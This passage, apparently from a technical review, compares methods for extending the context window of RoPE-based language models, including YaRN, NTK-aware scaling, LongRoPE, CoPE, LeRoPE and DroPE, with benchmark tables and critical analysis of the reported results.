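This matters if the vectors are long. Suppose a head's starting angle in pair 53 is at Jonasson's bound and |q||k| is 67, the value estimated for the Phi-1 head. In training, the pair would contribute −36 at both ends of the window. With NTK-aware scaling, it would contribute only −6 at 16,384 tokens. After Llama 2's usual scaling of the scores, this difference would multiply the weight of the most distant tokens relative to near ones by about 15.

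Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs go out of bounds, so developers have to set s higher than the extension they want. Peng and colleagues also report that the method works much better than position interpolation on a model without further training, but worse after fine-tuning.

### YaRN

YaRN chooses the slowing according to r, the number of turns a pair makes in the training window. If r is below 1, it divides the pair's frequency by s. If r is above 32, it leaves the pair alone. Between these limits, the new frequency is a weighted average of θ and θ/s:

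θ′ = (1 − γ)·θ/s + γ·θ, where γ = (r − 1)/31

The pairs that YaRN slows by the full factor are exactly the partial-cycle pairs. In Llama 2, these are pairs 46 to 63. Pairs 0 to 20 keep their speed, and pairs 21 to 45 get a mixture. Peng and colleagues chose the limits of 1 and 32 by experiment on Llama models and recommend tuning them for others. (In their main text, they misprint position interpolation as multiplying positions by s, but their appendix has the correct formula.)

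They treat partial-cycle pairs separately because such a pair has a different angle for every distance. A model could use the pair to work out a token's absolute position, with the first token as an anchor. They presume this but do not test it.

YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.30 when s = 4. This sharpens the softmax to counter its spread over more tokens. Pair 53 covers the same angles as in training, but its contribution to the score is therefore 30% larger.

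Peng and colleagues compared how much slowing different pairs reduces scores on standard short tests. They extended LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with 400 steps of fine-tuning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answer options each, the original model scored 35.7% and the version with position interpolation scored 25.9%, little better than guessing. The version with YaRN, without the score multiplier, scored 32.7%.

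Both extended models slow the partial-cycle pairs by the same factor of 16, so the 6.8-point gap between them comes from the full-cycle pairs. Slowing the partial-cycle pairs accounts for at most part of the remaining 3-point loss, since the fine-tuning text may also have contributed. The full YaRN method scored 30.0%, so the multiplier seems to have reduced accuracy on this short test.

### Raising the base much further

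Many developers raise the base far more than NTK-aware scaling requires. Code Llama, for example, uses 1,000,000. With a base of 500,000, Llama 2's pair 53 would turn by only 0.3 radians in 16,384 tokens, and it wouldn't reach the largest angle it reached in training until about 105,000 tokens.

Avoiding unseen angles doesn't require such a large change, but recognising matching content might. NTK-aware scaling gives a base of 40,900 for 16,384 tokens, less than half the minimum that *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* calculates for only 8,000 tokens. *CoPE* describes avoiding unseen angles and preserving the preference for similar tokens as separate lines of research that both lead to changes in the slow pairs.

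The drawback is that pair 53 now barely distinguishes near tokens from far ones. At 4,096 tokens it has turned by 0.08 radians, compared with 2.0 in the original model. A head that used the pair to lower the scores of tokens in the middle of the window must learn another way to do this, so a large increase in the base usually comes with substantial further training.

Qwen3 combines the two approaches. Its developers raised the base for long-text training, and *CoPE* describes applying YaRN at inference for still longer texts. If Qwen3's earlier training used 4,096-token texts and a base of 10,000, raising the base to 1,000,000 slowed pair 51, the pair at the model's band index, by a factor of 39. The window grew only eightfold, to 32,768 tokens, so the pair's largest angle fell from 2.7 radians to 0.54. YaRN with s = 4 then extends the window to 131,072 tokens and leaves the largest angle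 at 0.54.

### Do the slow pairs need extra slowing?

LongRoPE, a method from Microsoft, searches for a separate slowing factor for each pair instead of using a fixed formula, and scores the candidates by perplexity. LongRoPE2 keeps the search but scores candidates by needle-driven perplexity, which measures only how well the model recalls a distant passage.

Shang and colleagues argue that the slow pairs are undertrained. If so, even some angles within the trained range are unreliable. Li describes this as a move from theoretical periods to effective training periods.

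Pair 53 shows why the hypothesis is plausible. In a full Llama 2 window, it rotates by less than 0.6 radians for about half of the token pairs and by more than 1.5 radians for only about 6%, so the model gets little training on the larger angles. Position interpolation and YaRN both map the longest distances in a 16,384-token text to these larger angles. To keep the rotation below 1.5 radians, they would have to slow the pair by a factor of about 5.3 instead of 4.

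The main evidence is that, in Llama-3-8B, the search started full slowing at pair 30, which comes before the critical index. YaRN would slow that pair only partly. For an extension from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, it would slow pair 30 by a factor of about 8.6, compared with 16 for a pair that does not complete a cycle.

This supports the claim that the standard rules slow some pairs too little, but doesn't establish why. Extra slowing could also help because it reduces interference from pairs that turn several times in a long text. To test the hypothesis directly, one could train two models with the same window, one with many more long-distance examples, and see whether the best boundary moves towards the critical index.

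Shang and colleagues also train the extended model on both short and long texts to protect its performance on short ones.

### The high-norm band stays in place

Slowing a pair's rotation does not change the weights that produce its queries and keys. Oka and colleagues found that the large magnitudes also stay in roughly the same pairs, although further training could have moved them. The band index moved by no more than about three places in Llama 2 extended with YaRN, in Llama 3.1, and in Phi-3-small extended with LongRoPE.

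The YaRN result is unsurprising, since training was unlikely to move the band. Peng and colleagues trained that model for only 400 steps, and each partial-cycle pair covers the same angles in the new window as in the old one. A pair at the new band index makes 0.37 of a turn in the extended window, close to the 0.29 at the old index in the original window.

Llama 3.1 is a better test. Its window is 16 times as long as Llama 3's, but its published configuration slows the partial-cycle pairs by a factor of only 8, so each pair turns twice as far over the full window as in Llama 3. Oka and colleagues' variance formula predicts that this would move the band about three places towards the slow end, but the index moved three places towards the fast end.

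The band therefore seems to be inherited from earlier training rather than learned again for the new window. However, the index is an average over heads, so the bands in individual heads may have moved more than the average indicates.

### Matching the base to the training length

Since the band forms early and stays in place, Oka and colleagues tried to position it better from the start. They set the base equal to the training length, which puts the band near the slowest pair. The table gives perplexity for their small Wikipedia models, trained on 512-token texts.

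| Base in training | Base when running | 512 tokens | 1,512 tokens | 3,512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 19.58 | 21.19 | 27.42 |
| 512 | 3,512 | 21.28 | 20.27 | 23.00 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 19.39 | 43.63 | over 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.35 | 37.94 | over 100 |

Matching the base raises perplexity by about 1% at the training length but greatly reduces the degradation beyond it. Oka and colleagues call this a trade-off between interpolation and extrapolation.

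Unseen angles explain only part of the result. Reducing the base from 10,000 to 512 cuts the number of partial-cycle pairs in a head from 33 to 18, but those 18 still rotate far beyond their trained range. At 3,512 tokens, a pair at the band index has made about 1.5 turns, compared with 0.22 in training. Perplexity rises only to 27, although long vectors at unfamiliar angles should raise it much more.

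A larger model did not show the same benefit. Oka and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 1,024-token texts. With a base of 1,024, matching the training length, perplexity was 42 at 2,048 tokens and over 100 at 4,096. With a base of 10,000, it was slightly worse at 2,048 tokens (47) but better at 4,096 (58).

The matched model did well only when its base was also raised to 8,192 at run time. Perplexity was then 19.6 at 4,096 tokens and 22.9 at 8,192, but at the training length it rose from 19.9 to 21.1. Raising the base this way is almost identical to NTK-aware scaling, which would give a base of about 8,470 for the same extension. The results don't include the same adjustment for the model with a base of 10,000, so the gain may come from slowing the rotations at run time and have little to do with the base used in training.

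The small models provide a fairer comparison because Oka and colleagues fine-tuned all of them with YaRN on 1,512-token texts. At 15,512 tokens, perplexity was 20.5 for the model with matched bases and between 36 and 67 for those with larger bases. ALiBi, which uses no rotation and lowers attention scores steadily with distance, did better, at 18.4 without fine-tuning. None of these perplexity figures shows that a model can retrieve distant information.

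### When should slowing work?

Even at angles seen in training, a slowed pair can direct attention to the wrong tokens. Slowing a pair by a factor α gives a token r places back the relative angle that a token r/α places back had before. Wu and colleagues argue that frequencies match the distances between related tokens in the data, and they derive a condition under which this change is right for the model.

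They call a task self-similar if its pattern of dependencies at a longer length is a stretched copy of the pattern at a shorter one. If information 500 tokens back matters in a 4,096-token text, then information 2,000 tokens back should matter equally in a 16,384-token text. Stretching multiplies each distance by α and slowing divides the frequency by α, so the positional contrast stays the same:

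1 − cos((θ/α)(αr)) = 1 − cos(θr)

By this measure, the pair is exactly as useful as before. The dependency width grows from W to αW, so the best frequency also falls from π/W to π/(αW).

Wu and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task with sequences of eight labelled items, each followed by a query whose correct label was always that of the fifth item. The network could succeed by attending either to the middle of the sequence or to a fixed distance back from the query. When given 16 items, the unmodified network attended to the same fixed distance back. After position interpolation with α = 2, it attended towards the middle. Slowing the rotation therefore helps if the answer's distance from the query grows with the length of the text, and hurts if that distance stays fixed.

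One study tested whether natural language is self-similar by measuring the mutual information between tokens at different distances in a large training corpus. Mutual information is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about another. The study repeated the measurement with several tokenisers. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which shortens every distance measured in tokens. The curves of mutual information against distance had similar shapes for the different tokenisers.

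This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because it compares different ways of splitting the same text into tokens, not short documents with long ones. Changing the vocabulary probably stretches distances much less than the factors of 4 to 32 common in context extension. Some dependencies also do not get longer in longer documents, since an adjective is about as close to its noun in a novel as in a short letter.

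The condition may therefore hold for some distances but not others. The distance between related sections could grow with the length of a document, while grammatical links stay between nearby words. This would be a good reason to slow the partial-cycle pairs and leave the fast ones unchanged, as YaRN does, although Wu and colleagues analyse only uniform slowing.

Their arithmetic test is consistent with this interpretation. They gave Llama 2 long lists of unrelated sums with numbers of one to five digits. Longer lists contain more sums, but the digits within each sum stay just as close together. Position interpolation let the model answer some sums beyond 4,096 tokens but reduced accuracy at every length. At 16,000 tokens, the perplexity of the answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 from guessing digits at random. Testing a version that slows only the partial-cycle pairs would show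 whether slowing the fast pairs reduced accuracy.

### A separate setting for each head

Uniform slowing also applies the same factor to every head, even though heads use the pairs differently. If a head uses pair 0 with φ = 1 to attend to the previous token, slowing the pair by a factor of 4 would move that pair's largest contribution to four tokens back. A head that attends to a topic anywhere in the text needs its slow pairs to cover the whole window.

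*AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model learn these settings. Each head gets its own rotation frequencies and its own rule for scaling attention scores as the text gets longer, although in models such as Llama 3, heads that share keys also share frequencies. The paper extends Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by starting from YaRN's settings and training only the new parameters on 100 texts. At 64,000 tokens, the extended model's RULER accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 12.8% for YaRN. At 8,000 tokens, it was 82.1%, compared with 75.8% for YaRN and 82.4% for the original model.

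YaRN had no training in that comparison. In a fairer one, both versions trained on the same number of tokens, about 600 million, updating only small added matrices instead of all the weights. AdaRoPE still led at a context length of 64,000 tokens, 69.1% to 61.6%.

Most of the learned changes were in the slow pairs. Their frequencies tended to be lower than YaRN's in the early layers and higher in the deeper layers. This partly supports the claim that slow pairs need extra slowing, but suggests that the right amount depends on the layer. However, the plot shows proportional changes, and even a large one has little effect in a pair that hardly turns.

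Better frequencies also account for only part of the gain. In SmolLM-2, a smaller model, accuracy at 64,000 tokens was 15.8% with learned frequencies and learned score multipliers, 11.5% with YaRN, and 10.0% with learned frequencies alone.

### Settings that change with the text

A fixed slowing factor also affects texts short enough not to need it. Dynamic NTK, an older method that Peng and colleagues describe, sets s to max(1, current length/L) in the NTK-aware formula and recalculates it as the text grows. The stored keys need new rotations whenever s changes.

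*Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original rotations for tokens up to 2,048 places back. For tokens farther away, it divides both positions by a whole number G and rounds down. G is the text length divided by the training length, rounded up, so in texts no longer than the training length, G is 1 and the rotations don't change.

For Llama 2, G would be 4 in a 16,384-token text. Pair 53's angle would increase normally to 1.0 radian at a distance of 2,048 tokens, drop to about 0.25 just beyond that, then rise to 2.0 at the far end of the text. Tokens 600 and 2,400 places back would therefore get about the same angle. This kind of ambiguity is a serious defect according to Wu and colleagues' theory, but models seem to tolerate it.

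Tang and colleagues tested this method without further training. The table shows RULER accuracy, in per cent, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with an original context window of about 256,000 tokens.

| Method | 256,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 74.7 | 67.2 | 26.8 |
| YaRN | 62.2 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Dynamic NTK | 74.9 | 69.8 | 53.0 |
| Jet-Long | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

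YaRN's fixed factor lowers this model's score by more than 12 points in its original window, while the methods that adjust to the text cause no loss there. Jet-Long also had the best average on smaller Qwen3 base models, by 2.0 to 4.8 points up to 128,000 tokens. On a chat version of Qwen3-8B, however, Dynamic NTK scored almost 3 points higher than Jet-Long at 64,000 tokens.

Two further tests suggest that much of Jet-Long's advantage comes from the fast pairs. Removing normal rotation for nearby tokens cut the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 77% to 4%. When nearby tokens kept normal rotation, any window from 256 to 8,192 tokens worked nearly as well as the best one. A 256-token window matters much more for fast pairs, because Qwen3's partial-cycle pairs turn by less than 3 degrees over that distance.

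In the second test, Tang and colleagues replaced the rounded positions for distant tokens with YaRN-style slowing. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 7.0 points at 64,000 tokens and by 4.3 points at 128,000. The two versions give the partial-cycle pairs almost the same angles, so the drop in accuracy probably comes from the faster pairs, which YaRN leaves at or near full speed even for distant tokens.

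## What happens if the slow rotations are stopped or learned?

Context-extension methods start with a model that has learned to use its slow pairs. Developers can instead change the rotations during training, which gives the model time to adapt. The changes range from stopping only the slowest pairs to removing all rotation from a finished model.

### Leaving the slowest pairs unrotated

Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. With p = 0.75 and a base of 10,000, the unrotated pairs are those that would turn by 0.001 radians per token or less. In an 8,192-token window, these are all the pairs that would not complete a cycle, plus a few that would make up to 1.3 turns.

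They trained versions of Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, from scratch on English Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and used 8,192-token texts. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

| Rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
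| Slowest 25% unrotated | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest 25% unrotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Slowest 75% unrotated | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| No rotation | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated lowers perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and by 0.01% on FlanV2. These gains are very small, and on Wikipedia even leaving the fastest quarter unrotated helps slightly. It is safer to conclude only that a model trained without the slow rotations does no worse at this length. With 75% of the pairs unrotated, every remaining pair completes a turn within about 63 tokens, and perplexity on Wikipedia rises by 1.5%.

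*LeRoPE* repeats the comparison with a 217-million-parameter model and 2,048-token texts. Leaving either the slowest quarter or the slowest half of the pairs unrotated lowered the loss by 0.0006, less than the variation between random seeds (0.001 to 0.002). The slowest half included pairs that would have made more than three turns in the window. Released models can fail when such pairs stop rotating after training, so a model trained without those rotations evidently learns to compensate for their absence.

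Barbero and colleagues expected p-RoPE to help most on longer texts but lacked the computing resources to test this. *LeRoPE* tests it on a small scale, at up to twice the training length, using 2.5-billion-parameter models with YaRN applied. Beyond the training length, perplexity was 8.84 with p-RoPE and 8.86 with ordinary RoPE.

Some open models left part of each head unrotated before p-RoPE existed, including Phi-1 and two that Barbero and colleagues cite, GPT-NeoX and DeepSeek-V2. But such models usually rotate the rest of the head at the full range of speeds, from fast to slow, so they can still have partial-cycle pairs, as Phi-1 does. The half-rotated models in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* collapsed at twice their training length unless their slow frequencies were also removed, so adding unrotated dimensions does not by itself solve the problem of unseen angles.

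*Fourier Position Embedding* (Hua, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more targeted method, which stops exactly the pairs with θ < 2π/L and adds weaker waves of other frequencies to each pair that still rotates. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained this way on 512-token texts kept a stable accuracy at finding a five-digit number in longer texts, while a RoPE model's accuracy fell to zero at twice the training length. In separate tests of the two changes on a smaller model, stopping the slow pairs improved the fit more at the training length, and adding waves improved it more on longer texts. One would expect the opposite if slow pairs mattered only beyond L.

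### Tapering the slow pairs

*CoPE* avoids a sharp boundary between rotated and unrotated pairs. Pairs at least as fast as a chosen frequency θ_start get a weight of 1. For slower pairs, the weight is

w(θ) = ½[1 + cos(π(θ_start − θ)/(θ_start − θ_min))]

where θ_min is the frequency of the slowest pair. The weight falls smoothly from 1 at θ_start to 0 at θ_min.

The argument for this taper is based on writing the score as a sum of waves over distance. Removing every wave below a cut-off frequency is the same as subtracting a blurred copy of the score. The blurring function oscillates and fades only in proportion to 1/distance, so the remaining score has ripples, known as ringing, which could make some distant tokens score too high. A gradual taper makes the ripples fade faster.

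The paper is inconsistent about what the weight multiplies. In the theorem about ringing, a cut-off removes the slow pairs' contributions from the score, including the content they carry. But the paper describes the implementation as changing the initial rotation frequencies, so a pair with a weight of zero would stop rotating and still carry content.

The second version is more plausible because CoPE scored 62.4% on MMLU, against 62.2% for ordinary RoPE, and deleting many pairs close to Llama 3's high-norm band would probably have lowered accuracy somewhat. But if the weight does multiply the frequency, the theorem does not describe the method tested in the experiments.

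The experiments extend Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by raising the base to 10 million and training on another 20 billion tokens, followed by instruction tuning. CoPE tapers the slowest 20 of the 64 pairs. Tests beyond 64,000 tokens also use YaRN. The table shows HELMET scores, averaged over five types of task, or three at 256,000 tokens.

| Task | Method | 8,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
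|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | RoPE | 55.7 | 52.9 | 44.3 | 14.4 |
| | Hard cut-off | 54.8 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 18.2 |
| | CoPE | 58.1 | 58.7 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| Summarisation | RoPE | 29.2 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| | Hard cut-off | 25.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| | CoPE | 29.8 | 30.9 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| Recall | RoPE | 99.8 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.1 |
| | Hard cut-off | 99.8 | 94.4 | 82.1 | 36.9 |
| | CoPE | 99.6 | 97.9 | 76.0 | 34.0 |

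CoPE has the best average at every length, but the RoPE baseline looks weak. The baseline's summarisation score falls to 11.1 at 64,000 tokens, the length it was trained on, even though it still recalls 97.6% of the requested items. Summarisation and question answering account for about 95% of CoPE's lead in the average at that length. On RULER, the two models score almost the same at 64,000 tokens (76.9 for RoPE and 76.7 for CoPE).

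The difference in rotation also seems too small to explain these gaps. If the weight multiplies the frequency, no pair's angle differs between CoPE and RoPE by more than about 15 degrees over 64,000 tokens, or 2 degrees over 8,000. Yet CoPE's question-answering score at 8,000 tokens is double RoPE's (13.1 against 6.5). In one of the paper's sample answers, the RoPE model correctly named a speakeasy but then continued with invented dialogue, so some of the gap may come from how well each model learned to stop after answering. Training each model a second time could help check this.

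Ringing doesn't convincingly explain the hard cut-off's results either. At a base of 10 million, the fastest pair that CoPE tapers has a period of about 408,000 tokens. If the hard cut-off starts at the same pair, its ripples would be longer than any text in the test. The hard cut-off also has better recall than CoPE at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, where distant ripples should do the most harm.

The gains beyond the training length are more convincing. At 256,000 tokens, CoPE scores 46.9 on RULER, compared with 28.9 for RoPE, and both the taper and the hard cut-off improve recall on HELMET. Tapering 29 or 34 pairs also beats ordinary RoPE, but by less than tapering 20.

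### Learning the rotation frequencies

When the speeds are learned, as in *LeRoPE*, the fast pairs stay close to their usual speeds, while one slower pair becomes dominant and makes about half a turn per window. In the 2.5-billion-parameter model this is pair 17, whose period grows from about 840 tokens to 4,170 in a 2,048-token window. Removing its contribution raised the loss by 0.76, compared with 0.07 or less for any other pair.

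Learning the frequencies gives a small but consistent gain within the training length. At the largest size, ordinary RoPE would need 3.4% more computation to reach the same loss. In the 217-million-parameter model, learned frequencies lowered the loss for all three seeds, by an average of 0.0066. Simply raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 gave more than half of this improvement. In a single comparison, freezing the frequencies at values learned in an earlier run gave 64% of the gain, so part of the benefit may come from letting the frequencies change during training.

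Giving each head and layer its own frequencies did not help in this experiment, although separate settings did help AdaRoPE extend trained models to longer texts. The results may differ because *LeRoPE* trains and compares these versions at a single length rather than extending them to longer texts.

Beyond the training length, LeRoPE degrades faster than ordinary RoPE if nothing slows its rotations. The dominant pair's contribution, which is negative within the window, becomes positive at about 1.1 times the training length and peaks at about 1.65 times. At that peak, the pair raises a token's score by as much as it lowers the score of a token in the middle of the window.

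Slowing only the dominant pair was enough to prevent the rapid rise in perplexity. Because this change leaves the other 31 pairs alone, the result is unusually direct evidence about the cause. It may not apply to models with fixed frequencies, where no single pair dominates.

With YaRN, LeRoPE had a lower perplexity than ordinary RoPE at positions between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens (8.78 against 8.86). It was also better on average at finding a single item in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Learned frequencies therefore increase the need for a context-extension method but work well with one.

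### Making every pair complete a cycle

Another option is to speed up the slow pairs so that each completes at least one turn within the training length. Hua and colleagues tested this in toy models with 20 million parameters and a training length of 512 tokens. One version rounds every frequency to the nearest one that completes a whole number of turns in that length. The table gives the loss.

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
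|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 5.50 | 6.01 | 7.16 |
| Ordinary RoPE with QK-norm | 5.46 | 5.56 | 6.66 |
| Whole turns only | 5.72 | 5.86 | 6.67 |
| No rotation | 5.65 | 6.03 | 6.99 |

With rotations that complete whole turns, the model degrades less beyond 512 tokens but performs worse within that length, even compared with no rotation. A very small base has a similar trade-off.

QK-norm helps ordinary RoPE beyond its training length but does not help the version with whole turns. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that large values in the slow pairs contribute to the failure. This is plausible, but the models are extremely small, and QK-norm acts on every pair, not only the slow ones.

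Another approach reduces how far a pair needs to turn. In *Beyond Real*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) compute a second set of attention scores by turning each query 90 degrees and keeping the same keys. Each pair then covers two ranges of angles during training. They argue that half a turn is now enough for the model to meet every value of sine and cosine. But half a turn still leaves a quarter of the circle uncovered, and covering every angle takes three quarters of a turn. The method could help the fastest partial-cycle pairs but would make little difference to those that barely move.

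Huo and Li (2026), in *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, use rotation only for nearby tokens. In their small eight-layer model, six layers use rotation and attend only to the latest 256 tokens, while the other two attend to the whole text without rotation.

In the first version, Periodic RoPE, the position count restarts every 256 tokens. This causes errors when a query and key lie on either side of a restart, because a distance of 10 tokens, for example, becomes −246. The harmonic version corrects this by making every pair of dimensions complete a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, from 48 for the fastest to one for the slowest, so distances of 10 and −246 produce the same rotation.

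Huo and Li trained the models on 768-token texts and tested them at 16,000 tokens. On held-out training data, perplexity was 7.15 with the harmonic version, 8.07 with Periodic RoPE, 20.7 with YaRN and 62.9 with ordinary RoPE. Both periodic versions picked the correct five-digit number out of eight candidates at least 99% of the time, while ordinary RoPE was close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

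The failure of the ordinary RoPE model is hard to explain. Huo and Li attribute it to unseen angles, but RoPE scores depend only on the distance between tokens, which never exceeds 255 in the rotated layers. In exact arithmetic, there would be no new relative angles at 16,000 tokens. Rounding errors at large positions or a difference in the code could be responsible. The comparison between the two periodic versions is more reliable and shows that the harmonic frequencies remove a real error. Huo and Li credit the successful retrieval to the combination of local and unrotated layers, not to the harmonic frequencies.

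### Removing rotation after training

The most drastic change is to remove the rotation from every pair. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DroPE, a method that does this to a trained model and then briefly continues training at the original length.

Their argument starts with the partial-cycle pairs, which any scaling method must slow to stay within the range of angles seen in training. Slowing them changes the attention scores that distant tokens receive in heads that match content. Removing the rotation eliminates the need to slow these pairs. They say that a head with 64 coordinates, a base of 10,000 and a 32,000-token window has at least five partial-cycle pairs, but the formula for the critical index gives only two.

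A model without rotation can still learn the order of tokens from the causal mask, because later tokens can attend to more of the text, but it learns this slowly. At the start of training, the token vectors are nearly alike, so an unrotated head scores every token almost equally and gets little signal about which positions to favour. Rotation makes near and far tokens score differently even when their vectors are identical. Gelberg and colleagues prove that the training signal for position is initially weak without rotation, and they measured a weaker signal than with rotation in every layer they compared.

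They therefore use rotation for most of training and remove it near the end. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens with RoPE, then on 2 billion without it. Its perplexity matched that of a model trained with RoPE on all 16 billion tokens and was lower than that of a model trained without rotation from the start. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on three retrieval tasks at twice the training length.

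| Model | Several keys requested | One key among many | Several values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| Rotated and unrotated layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| Never rotated | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

All these models had the same training budget. DroPE is best on every task, but the model that never had rotation comes close on two of them. Much of the ability to retrieve from longer texts therefore seems to come from having no rotation, and the early training with RoPE seems to help mainly when the model must find several items at once. The model with both rotated and unrotated layers does much worse than Huo and Li's, although their test only required choosing between eight candidates.

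DroPE also works on released models. Gelberg and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B without rotation on 20 billion tokens. They put this at 0.5% of its original training, but it is about 1%, since Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. On three long-text tasks, DroPE averaged 26.1, compared with 21.9 for NTK-aware scaling, 19.1 for YaRN and 20.0 for the original model. For SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on 2,048-token texts, DroPE averaged 30.5 on five long-text tests and YaRN averaged 19.9.

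The comparisons with released models are less fair because the DroPE versions had billions of tokens of extra training and the scaled versions had none. Training a RoPE model for the same number of extra tokens before applying YaRN would correct this. Another useful control would be to stop only the partial-cycle pairs before retraining. DroPE removes the fast rotations as well as the slow ones, so its results can't show which of the two changes helps.

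Removing rotation eliminates only some of the large query and key coordinates. An informal comparison of the original Llama-2-7B with its DroPE version counted massive coordinates, as Jin and colleagues define them, over ten short texts. The DroPE version had 39% fewer in its queries and 11% fewer in its keys, while the value vectors hardly changed. Rotation is therefore not necessary to maintain large query and key coordinates once they exist, although much longer training without it might remove more of them.

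The DroPE model also depends less on these values. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 1.3 to about 1,500 in the original model but only from 1.5 to 23 in the DroPE version. Such low starting perplexities suggest that the models had already learned the test text well, so the exact figures may not carry over to unfamiliar text. In a passkey test with 20 prompts, replacing the largest coordinate in each head with an average value cut the original model's accuracy from 100% to zero. The DroPE model scored 60% both before and after the replacement, so it depended less on large values but was also worse at the task to begin with.
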